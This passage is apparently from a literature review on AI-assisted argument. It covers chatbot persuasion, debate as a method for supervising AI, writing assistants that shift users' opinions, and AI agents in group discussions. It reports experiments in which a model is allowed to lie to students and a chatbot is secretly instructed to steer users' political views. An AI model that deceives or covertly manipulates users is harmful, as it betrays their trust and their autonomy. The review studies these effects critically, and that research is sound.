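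Later work suggests that the advantage depends on what the listener already knows. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. The first conversation was about a question the student had answered with great confidence. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with the students, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. The last conversation was about a question on which they were very unsure, and there being right didn't help GPT-4.5 persuade them. In the first experiment, it succeeded 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones, a difference that could be chance.

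This fits Mercier and Sperber's idea that listeners check a claim against what they already believe. People who know little about a subject have the most reason to ask for advice, but unlike confident people, they have nothing to check it against.

An AI assistant's past mistakes made students much harder to persuade only if they were shown the correct answers. When students saw the correct answer after each of the first four conversations, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. When they never saw the correct answers, the figures were 89% and 90%. In another experiment, the fifth question was one that students had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong still talked 48% of them out of the right answer.

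In most political and personal disputes, nobody reveals the correct answer afterwards. Users can also get this result without asking for lies, because someone who sincerely holds a mistaken view and asks a chatbot to defend it is giving it the same task the researchers did.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments agreed to discuss a political topic for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for everyday tasks. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one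 openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of covert arguments moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

This was partly because the chatbot had few opportunities. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so. But among those who did get at least one such argument because of the covert instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities didn't change their views more. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, people in the covert group were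 more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased, and less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues studied whether a company could secretly steer its users. Unlike the company, someone using a chatbot in a quarrel doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. But they have to keep their opponent reading, and an opponent who isn't being paid can stop at any time. A single pasted post also loses some of AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The large effects in the laboratory are therefore probably near the upper end of what a pasted argument does to an opponent.

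### Two advocates before a judge

In all of these experiments, the AI argued without an opposing advocate. If both sides of a dispute use chatbots, the audience hears two strong cases. AI safety researchers have studied this situation to find out whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. They compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is right about half the time.

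Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges to assess factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The judges could question the AI systems, which had access to relevant sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

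A single adviser changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, and about half the time when the reverse was true. Adding a second advocate mainly reduced the harm from wrong advice. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, but in only 8.6% of debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used obscure scientific topics on which roughly half the judges started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

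The improvement is modest. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and with only about 90 judges in the debate condition, 57.6% isn't clearly better than that. Combining judges' answers in small groups, with more weight given to the more confident answers, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Two strong advocates seem to help a judge find the truth, and they are much safer than one. This supports the prediction that chatbot advocacy works best when both sides have it. But the judges had advantages that readers of a public thread lack. They had agreed to read both sides, the speeches in Carro and colleagues' debates were short, and every question had a correct answer. Carro and colleagues also note that earlier results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting judges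 answer alone. Advocates may therefore be most useful when they bring the judge new information.

It is less clear that people can also delegate the judging. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges without giving them any prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Someone who pastes both sides of a quarrel into a chatbot and asks who is right may get a worse answer than if they had asked the disputed question directly.

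### People who argue with AI help

The main gap in this research is that most of it tests AI systems as persuaders, not as proxies for people who may choose the points, edit the text and have to answer replies. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their 2026 experiments to keep AI text out of the humans' messages, so their results don't show how a debater would do with a chatbot's help. Such a debater might combine the AI's supply of facts with a better sense of which ones matter to the listener, or might just slow the AI down.

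*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. British adults wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT also wrote one for them, based on their own paragraph, their bullet points or just a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. Participants could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their view. They left it unchanged 77% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

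When 7,996 other people read a selection of these paragraphs, the AI-assisted ones moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the unaided ones. This is much less than AI's lead in live conversation. One likely reason is that the AI's paragraphs were not much longer, since writers had to produce at least 100 words and the AI mostly produced 100 to 150. But readers found the AI paragraphs much more informative, so those paragraphs may have contained more information in a similar length.

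The AI's version was 2.9 points more persuasive when it had greatly changed how the writer came across, but no more persuasive when it had barely changed that impression. It changed this impression most when the writer gave it only a rating or bullet points, and least when it rewrote a full paragraph. This suggests that light editing gains a writer little, and that the persuasive benefit comes from handing over more of the work.

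The AI versions also made people seem more confident and more extreme in their opinions than their own paragraphs did. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning a new group of writers about the effect didn't make them edit more. So a person may end up with a slightly more convincing argument for a view that isn't quite theirs, and then have to defend it.

Röttger and colleagues' readers couldn't reply, however, so nobody had to defend a position. The covert experiment on Reddit put AI-written comments into real arguments, but the AI wasn't arguing on behalf of any human party. A more direct test would give a chatbot to one of two people in a live dispute, then measure whether the opponent and any bystanders changed their minds and whether they ended up closer to the truth.

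## Writing experiments: what happens to the person who delegates

People who ask a chatbot for an argument are usually the first to read it, and they tend to read it as a draft of their own opinion rather than an attempt to persuade them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment on how this affects people, in which Maurice Jakesch, a doctoral student in information science, asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had help from an AI assistant that favoured one side, and they were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to take that side in their paragraph. They were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

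### Opinions that shift during writing

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another had an assistant built on GPT-3.5. As they typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could add to the essay by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing but got no suggestions.

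On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. These people may already have differed from the rest, but people who reject every argument for testing are probably more likely to oppose it, which would hide such a shift.

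For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and some were given biased suggestions from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Again, people who were given suggestions moved towards the assistant's side, while the views of those who wrote alone didn't change.

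About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before they wrote or telling them about it immediately afterwards didn't reduce the shift. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), Williams-Ceci says this surprised her team because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

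Warnings about AI sometimes work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified cases with the help of a biased AI system, and those who knew that it could make mistakes generally copied its bias less. But a classification has a right answer, so a wary person can check it. The argument from the Eighth Amendment isn't a mistake that a wary writer could catch. A writer who knows that an assistant favours one side also still has to find the arguments it left out.

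Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after people wrote, so the shift may fade, as most of the effect of AI conversations did within months. The researchers also chose which side the assistant took. Someone who asks a chatbot to defend their own view has in effect chosen an assistant biased in their favour and may become more convinced, but these experiments didn't test that.

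### How suggestions steer a writer

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because the inconsistency is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from what they wrote. Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. Her experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

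Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked more closely at the writing itself. They had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that took a side, then immediately interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's original experiment. The interviews suggest a process with three steps:

1. The suggestion interrupts the writer. It appears after about two seconds without typing, which is often when people are working out what to say next. One participant explained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."
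2. The writer checks whether they agree. This is easier than coming up with a point, and the standard is low. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another stopped reading the suggestions to the end after about four sentences and just pressed tab.
3. The writer makes the suggestion their own. They shorten it, soften it or add a personal example. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people, and then wrote about his or her own experience to explain why it was true.

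Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered, and even the ideas they rejected influenced what they wrote. Two people who disliked the assistant's positive suggestions wrote rebuttals to them, so their topics still came from the assistant.

The logs are consistent with this account. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay. It also raised the odds that people wrote about the topic in their own words by 65%, which may help explain why people in the later experiments who accepted no suggestions still changed their minds.

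These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. It based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so someone writing about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. A better test is to compare people randomly assigned to a positive or a critical assistant. These groups did write about different topics. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

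Bhat and colleagues deliberately studied a strong case, in which an opinionated assistant made suggestions at the writer's cursor. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a complete rebuttal isn't interrupted in the same way, since they may not have started thinking. But they still have to decide whether they agree with the rebuttal, and they will probably find it just as easy to accept points that aren't wrong but that they would never have made.

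### Changes in meaning and voice

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it little or not at all, mostly for information or advice. The other 27 had it generate a large part of the text.

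The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. They didn't report struggling any less with the writing. Light users' answers and essays looked much like those of people who wrote without AI.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it, so the neutral essays don't show that the chatbot talked people out of having an opinion. Those who let it write may have had no firm view on money and happiness to begin with, in which case a neutral essay would represent them quite well.

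A second test in the same paper avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original essays and the comments to three LLMs and compared the results with the students' revisions. The LLMs made much larger changes than the students and replaced far more of the vocabulary. Their changes also went in much the same direction, while the students' small changes were of many kinds.

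This happened even when the model was told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, the essay said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America wasn't ready. The premise now supported the opposite conclusion, and the "perhaps" was gone. In a dispute, an opponent could fairly attack the student for an error that the edit introduced. Light editing is therefore safe only if the writer checks the edited version against the original, which is some of the work they hoped to avoid.

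The LLMs also made essays less personal. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. LLM-written essays generally relied less on personal experience and more on logic and statistics than essays written by people. Such an edit may make an essay look better argued, but in a local dispute the deleted experience could be the only evidence the writer has that nobody else does.

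### What readers conclude about the writer

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers look more extreme, which seems to conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that it made them look more neutral. The likely reason is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the AI the writer's position, if only as a rating out of 100, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could give it just the question. A chatbot may well hedge if it hasn't been given its user's position, but if it has, it may argue for that position more forcefully than the user would.

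In Röttger and colleagues' main study, 10,017 readers judged paragraphs by 1,501 writers without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme with AI help, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also seemed friendlier and less angry. The largest change on these scales, 23.4 points, was in how informative readers found the paragraphs.

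AI help also changed readers' impressions of who the writers were. The odds of a writer seeming more educated were about five times as high with AI help, and the odds of seeming richer or a native English speaker were about four times as high. The AI made the most difference to how weak writers came across. Perceived confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem unusually unsure of themselves, and by 2.6 points for those who already seemed very confident.

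Röttger and colleagues measured the difference between two impressions of the same person. They call these changes distortions, but the difference doesn't show which impression was more accurate. The AI's version might better represent someone who holds a firm view but writes hesitantly. Among writers who preferred the AI's version, 52% said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than their own text.

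Writers generally disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme or changing how their emotions or background came across. They rated the acceptability of AI making their writing clearer at 80.8 out of 100, compared with 35.0 for making their political stance seem more extreme. Yet warning people about the unwelcome changes did not make them less likely to choose the AI paragraph.

One explanation is that the changes people like are hard to separate from the ones they don't. Readers who thought a writer was confident and clear also tended to think the writer was extreme. Röttger and colleagues tested this by having the AI write several versions of each paragraph and picking the one they predicted would best preserve the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity by more than half. It also made writers seem less confident and clear than the usual AI paragraph did, and the share of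 writers who preferred the AI's version to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance had no clear effect.

Accepting the changes brought a practical reward. In another follow-up, readers could send some of a 20p payment to a paragraph's author, knowing that the amount would triple and that the author could choose to send some back. They sent 1.56p more to authors who had used AI. The difference was 2.49p when the AI had greatly changed the impression an author made, but only 0.58p when the impression had changed little. Much of the trust therefore depended on an impression the AI had altered. An opponent who later speaks to the writer may find them less sure of the position and more willing to compromise than the text suggested.

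### Effectiveness and authenticity

Röttger and colleagues' writers gave their opinions on a topic without replying to anyone. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an online argument, counterspeech, which means replies that challenge harmful or misleading posts. They asked 550 people to answer two posts sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, one based on statistics and one on a personal story. Some wrote alone. Others wrote a draft and then had AI rewrite it, or had AI help from the start, either through buttons such as "make it substantial" or through a chat window. The writers then rated their own replies from 1 to 7.

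| How people wrote | Effectiveness | Sounds like me | Reflects my thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Own draft, then AI rewrite | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |
| AI help from the start, with buttons | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| AI help from the start, with open chat | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |

All three kinds of help made people think their replies were more effective but sounded less like their own voice. Only open chat clearly reduced how well the replies reflected people's own thoughts. When people wrote a draft first, the AI rarely changed the type of argument. It mostly made the reply longer and more complex, with more facts.

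This looks like a good trade for people who care more about what they say than how they say it. But the writers themselves judged whether the replies reflected their thoughts, and participants in Bhat and colleagues' study were poor judges of how much an assistant had influenced them. Some writers may have rated a reply as true to their thoughts because they had come to agree with it.

Li and colleagues hope that AI will encourage more people to speak up, because people who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it. However, people with AI help were no more willing to post than people without it. Something else, such as caring a lot about vaccines, may make people both more confident in their replies and more willing to post them.

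Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, had participants rate one another's replies to hateful comments. Replies written with AI scored higher on all five measures, including persuasiveness, with the biggest difference in empathy. But there were only ten participants, and they always wrote their AI-assisted reply after answering the same comment without AI. They also took longer with AI, at 3.88 minutes per reply compared with 2.52.

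Some of Schmidt and Koch's participants wanted to express anger, and the assistant kept steering them towards empathy. Its instructions ranked its own guidelines for a good reply above what the user had written. This is an odd priority for a proxy, though it may suit a moderator, because someone targeted by the abuse may reasonably want the reply to show their anger.

### Whether delegation weakens or trains the skill of arguing

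People who get used to having a chatbot argue for them might get worse at arguing themselves. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble recalling what they had written.

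Lower brain activity is expected when software does part of the task, so it doesn't mean that anyone has lost a skill. To test for that, researchers have to take the tool away. Kosmyna and colleagues did so in a final session, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that the former ChatGPT users remained less engaged. But only 18 people took part in that session, including those who switched from writing without the tool to using it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also criticise the analysis of the brain recordings and point out inconsistencies in the reported results.

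Even if the recall problem is temporary, it matters in a dispute, because someone who can't remember what their post said will struggle to defend it an hour later.

Larger studies offer less direct evidence. In a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, those who routinely relied on AI reported less reflection and critical thinking, but people who dislike reflecting may be keener to use AI. *PAUSE* cites stronger evidence from 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. This is evidence that people retain less when they skip practice, though the problems didn't involve arguing.

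Evidence from classroom debates suggests the opposite. *Enhance College Students' Argumentation Skills and Critical Thinking through ChatGPT-assisted In-class Debates* compared ChatGPT-assisted debates with traditional debates and ordinary lessons among 60 Chinese college students. In essays written afterwards, the ChatGPT group produced more and better counterarguments, better reasons, and better warrants, the statements that explain why a piece of evidence supports a claim. But their scores on tests of critical thinking didn't improve.

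An earlier study, *Effects of chatbot-assisted in-class debates*, had a similar result. Before debating their classmates, students argued with a chatbot called Argumate, which helped them find support for their position and predict what the other side would say. They went on to use more claims, data and warrants. Neither study was a fully randomized experiment, and this one had 44 students from two classes, so differences between the classes could explain some of the gain.

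Unlike the essay writers, who could stop once the text was finished, the students in the debates had to face opponents after getting the AI's help, which gave them a reason to understand the arguments they had collected. The lack of any gain in critical thinking also fits Mercier and Sperber's distinction between producing arguments and evaluating them. A student can learn from a chatbot which objections to expect without getting better at judging whether they are sound.

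Limiting AI help may preserve some of the benefit. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, gave 24 students either no AI, unlimited AI or at most three prompts with short answers. Essay quality didn't differ measurably between the groups. In the limited group, 62.5% would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with 25% in the unlimited group, but the groups were so small that this is a difference of about three students.

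The order of work may matter more than the amount of help. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment on creative problem solving by Wong and Qiu (2026). People who used ChatGPT freely did better while they had it, but lost their advantage when they worked alone. Those who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them did best on the later solo task. This is close to the routine that de Jong and colleagues proposed for deliberation, though Wong and Qiu didn't test it on arguments. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the autocomplete experiments and *Reactive Writers*, told Science News that he too writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the initial idea is his.

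## Discussion experiments: groups that argue with AI help or through AI agents

Most of the people in those writing experiments worked alone and, unlike people in a discussion, never had to read anyone else's AI-assisted text. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a Reddit-like forum. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In the others, every member had the same private tool, which ran on GPT-4o.

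| Tool | What it gave the user | Members who used it | Effect on ratings of replies | Members whom others suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 13.8% |
| Chat | Answers to up to eight questions per topic | 94.4% | −0.18 | 38.9% |
| Conversation starter | Ideas for replying to a comment | 71.7% | −0.29 | 37.7% |
| Feedback | Advice on a draft | 74.8% | −0.09 | 39.1% |
| Suggestions | Three ready-made replies: one agreeing, one neutral, one disagreeing | 64.3% | +0.07 | 43.6% |

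(Participants rated the replies to their own comments from 1 to 5. The effects are relative to the groups without AI and adjust for age, politics and other characteristics.)

All four tools led people to write longer comments. With chat, the average length rose from 18.8 to 28.6 words. The conversation starter also spread participation more evenly, and comments written with its help had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply.

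But people liked having a tool more than they liked the effects of others having one. None of the tools improved their opinion of other people's comments. With chat or the conversation starter, they found those comments less informative, and all four tools increased the number of dislikes. Møller and colleagues report that people also rated the replies they received lower with every tool except suggestions, although only the conversation starter's effect is clear after the adjustments in the table. That tool got quieter people to join in, perhaps before they had much to say. Its users took up questions more often than any other kind of idea, in about a third of uses, and a question may well get a reply without moving the discussion forward.

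Møller and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite establish their conclusion that AI lowers the quality of the conversation that follows, even among people who aren't using it. Everyone in a group had the same tool, and the ratings cover all replies, including those written with AI. Isolating the effect on human replies would require comparing only those written without AI. The 680 people also formed 136 groups, about 27 per condition, and members of a group all read the same thread, so the differences between conditions are less certain than they would be with 680 independent participants.

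Suspicion of AI use may explain some of the low ratings. In the chat groups, people suspected 39% of the other members of using AI. 94% had used it at least once, but only 13–16% of comments shared any text with its answers. Readers who can't tell whether someone pasted an AI answer or only used AI to check a fact may rate both kinds of comment lower.

The suggestions tool avoided the low ratings, but probably not because it improved anyone's reasoning. It always offered one reply of each kind, and people chose the agreeing one 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21% of the time. On basic income, the figures were 51% and 20%. A group that replies this way will be pleasant to join, but its members will hear fewer objections.

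### Football fans with ChatGPT

Zeng and colleagues recruited 39 football fans for 13 debates on whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo is the better player. In each debate, a Messi supporter and a Ronaldo supporter took turns posting, then a third fan joined and all three could post freely. ChatGPT was the only outside source they could use, and the researchers watched their screens.

Participants wanted statistics and rebuttals, and often aggression. They found ChatGPT too neutral for a debate, so they told it to act as a professional debater or a fan, or pasted in an opponent's post and told it to fight back. One participant told ChatGPT that it hated Messi. Another asked for a poem with insulting jokes about his two opponents. One fan still found the output too mild after several attempts and added swearing by hand.

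A rebuttal generated from an opponent's post tends to accept the opponent's choice of what to compare. In one session, a Ronaldo supporter posted a lightly edited ChatGPT paragraph about Ronaldo's success in several leagues and his international titles. A Messi supporter pasted it into ChatGPT, asked for a counterargument, and got a paragraph with much the same structure and a different list of trophies. The Euro 2016 final came up six times in that session. The two sides can exchange lists like these without ever discussing whether trophies are the right test.

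The most common fallacy was the hasty generalization, a broad conclusion from too little evidence. One Ronaldo supporter asked ChatGPT for figures from both the Spanish league and the Champions League, but posted only those from the Champions League: 140 goals in 183 appearances for Ronaldo and 129 in 163 for Messi. He concluded that Ronaldo was better, apparently without noticing that these figures give Messi slightly more goals per match (0.79 against 0.77). Zeng and colleagues suggest that selective use of ChatGPT causes such errors, but football fans chose statistics selectively before ChatGPT existed, and the study had no comparison group without it.

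The same gap makes it hard to credit ChatGPT for the posts' civility. Only 23 of the 256 posts contained a personal attack, and participants borrowed concessions from ChatGPT, such as that Messi is "undeniably great", before arguing for Ronaldo. A coder using the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) might well count such a phrase as respect for the other side, whether or not the participant meant it.

The fans kept using their own knowledge alongside ChatGPT. Most of the statistics came from ChatGPT, but personal observations and concrete examples, which fans used more often, tended to come from the fans. In a dispute about Messi's failure to play in Hong Kong, for example, a fan who had been at the training session there took a paragraph from ChatGPT and added that Messi had taken part at first and then felt unwell.

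When the third person joined, some fans who were now outnumbered treated ChatGPT as a teammate. Others mostly stopped using it because writing prompts and reading the answers took too long. One kept it only for formatting and grammar. The turn-taking rule also ended then, so the newcomer may not have caused these changes. In the persuasion experiments, AI's lead over champion debaters came partly from replying almost instantly, and a person relaying messages to and from it loses much of that advantage.

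### AI that works for the whole group

Early experiments on AI in group discussion mostly tested it as a mediator. In the gun control experiment by Argyle and colleagues, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, an AI suggested rewordings to only one person in each pair of opponents, and that person could edit or ignore them. People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions, according to The Decoder's *Chatbots can improve online political debate, study finds*, and their views on gun policy didn't change. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of a group's common ground from members' written opinions and revises them in response to written criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

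Newer systems post messages in the discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built ArgumentBot to add arguments that a group has missed. They compiled a list of arguments from 66 European experts' answers about the use of AI in healthcare. Groups of four or five people then discussed the topic for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it with the words "Have you considered".

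The researchers ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and counted the distinct arguments that the human members of each group mentioned.

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

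The bot raised the count by 8–13% when it acted as a moderator, and labelling it as AI made no significant difference. In the second experiment, it had no clear effect on the number of arguments each person mentioned when it acted as an ordinary participant.

The bot offered each group three arguments, and the groups with a moderator gained between one and two arguments. Participants could have produced that gain just by taking up the bot's points, so the count doesn't indicate whether the bot prompted any new thinking. It seems to have done so in one transcript, where the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, one participant replied that AI could replace nurses at detecting problems, and another asked about unemployment among nurses. In a different group, the bot raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing health systems, and people carried on with their previous conversation.

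The count also includes only arguments on the experts' list. If a hospital porter had raised a problem that no expert had thought of, the score would not have changed. A group most needs its members to contribute this sort of local knowledge, as in the example of the flooding culvert.

Participants didn't feel that the discussions were more inclusive. In the second experiment, groups with the bot rated their opportunity to contribute lower, and in three of the four versions they found the discussion less representative, even though the bot hadn't changed how evenly people took part. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments sometimes had little to do with the discussion, and that ten minutes left little time for them.

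A dissenting AI may be particularly unwelcome if people take it for a person. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with 905 people, compared groups of three humans with groups in which AI personas replaced one or two members. In a creative task, the standardized scores for discussion quality were 0.12 for three humans, −0.74 for two humans with a contrarian AI, and 0.71 for two humans with a supportive one. These scores may partly reflect how smoothly the discussion went, and Mercier and Landemore's work suggests that some disagreement is useful.

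Other ways of helping a whole group have had mixed results. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, found that summaries improved people's comments but reduced their engagement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money between charities, and their average satisfaction was 4.5 whether or not an LLM facilitated the discussion.

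### Agents in student threads

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports more encouraging results from November 2026. Over four days, 221 students took part in nine discussion threads. Three threads had only human participants, three included agents without personas, and three included agents with personas based on real Reddit users. After every two human comments, one of four agents had a chance to respond. The agents' posts looked like the students' posts, though the students all knew that AI might be present.

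In the human-only threads, 63% of students never got a reply, compared with 27% in threads with agents and 21% in threads with persona agents. The agents' own replies may account for much of this drop, since they were there to respond. More surprisingly, the students' comments became more varied. The average similarity in meaning among human comments fell from 0.40 to about 0.30.

The agents' own comments were less varied than people's. When Chakraborty and colleagues had agents continue 120 Reddit threads without humans, the similarity score was 0.54, or 0.46 with personas, compared with 0.23 for the original human threads. Agents that write repetitive threads on their own can apparently still lead people to write more varied comments. The agents without personas often asked questions, while those with personas more often shared stories. Either may have given students something to respond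 to besides the opening prompt.

This doesn't contradict the theoretical prediction that sharing a chatbot narrows a group's range of arguments, because the students wrote their own comments. It is also weak evidence about disputes, because the students were discussing Thanksgiving memories. Digressions add useful variety to that kind of conversation, but in an argument about a road, the same measure would count off-topic comments as variety too. With only three threads per condition, one unusually lively thread could also have produced much of the difference between conditions.

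### Questions before the discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports the clearest improvement in a discussion of contested policies. The researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to discuss federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of live facial recognition. Before joining a group of three, some people spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew as opposed to assumed, and how an opponent might reason. It didn't argue for a side, and it told people who wanted facts to look them up. Others spent the same time answering similar questions in writing on their own or, in the control group, watching an unrelated video.

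Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than the control group, so a typical one did better than about 62% of control groups. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than people who had reflected alone. The benefit came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. People who had talked to the chatbot also reported more empathy for the other side and tended to change their opinions before the discussion, whereas people in the other conditions changed theirs after it.

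Written questions alone helped little, which fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason one-sidedly on their own. A chatbot that follows up on a vague answer applies some of the pressure a listener normally would.

However, the same LLM questioned the participants and scored the discussions. If people picked up some of its phrasing, it may have given higher scores to messages that resembled its own writing. The researchers checked its scores against another company's model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found them reliable, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. Human coders who don't know which groups had talked to the chatbot could settle the matter.

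### Agents that deliberate in people's place

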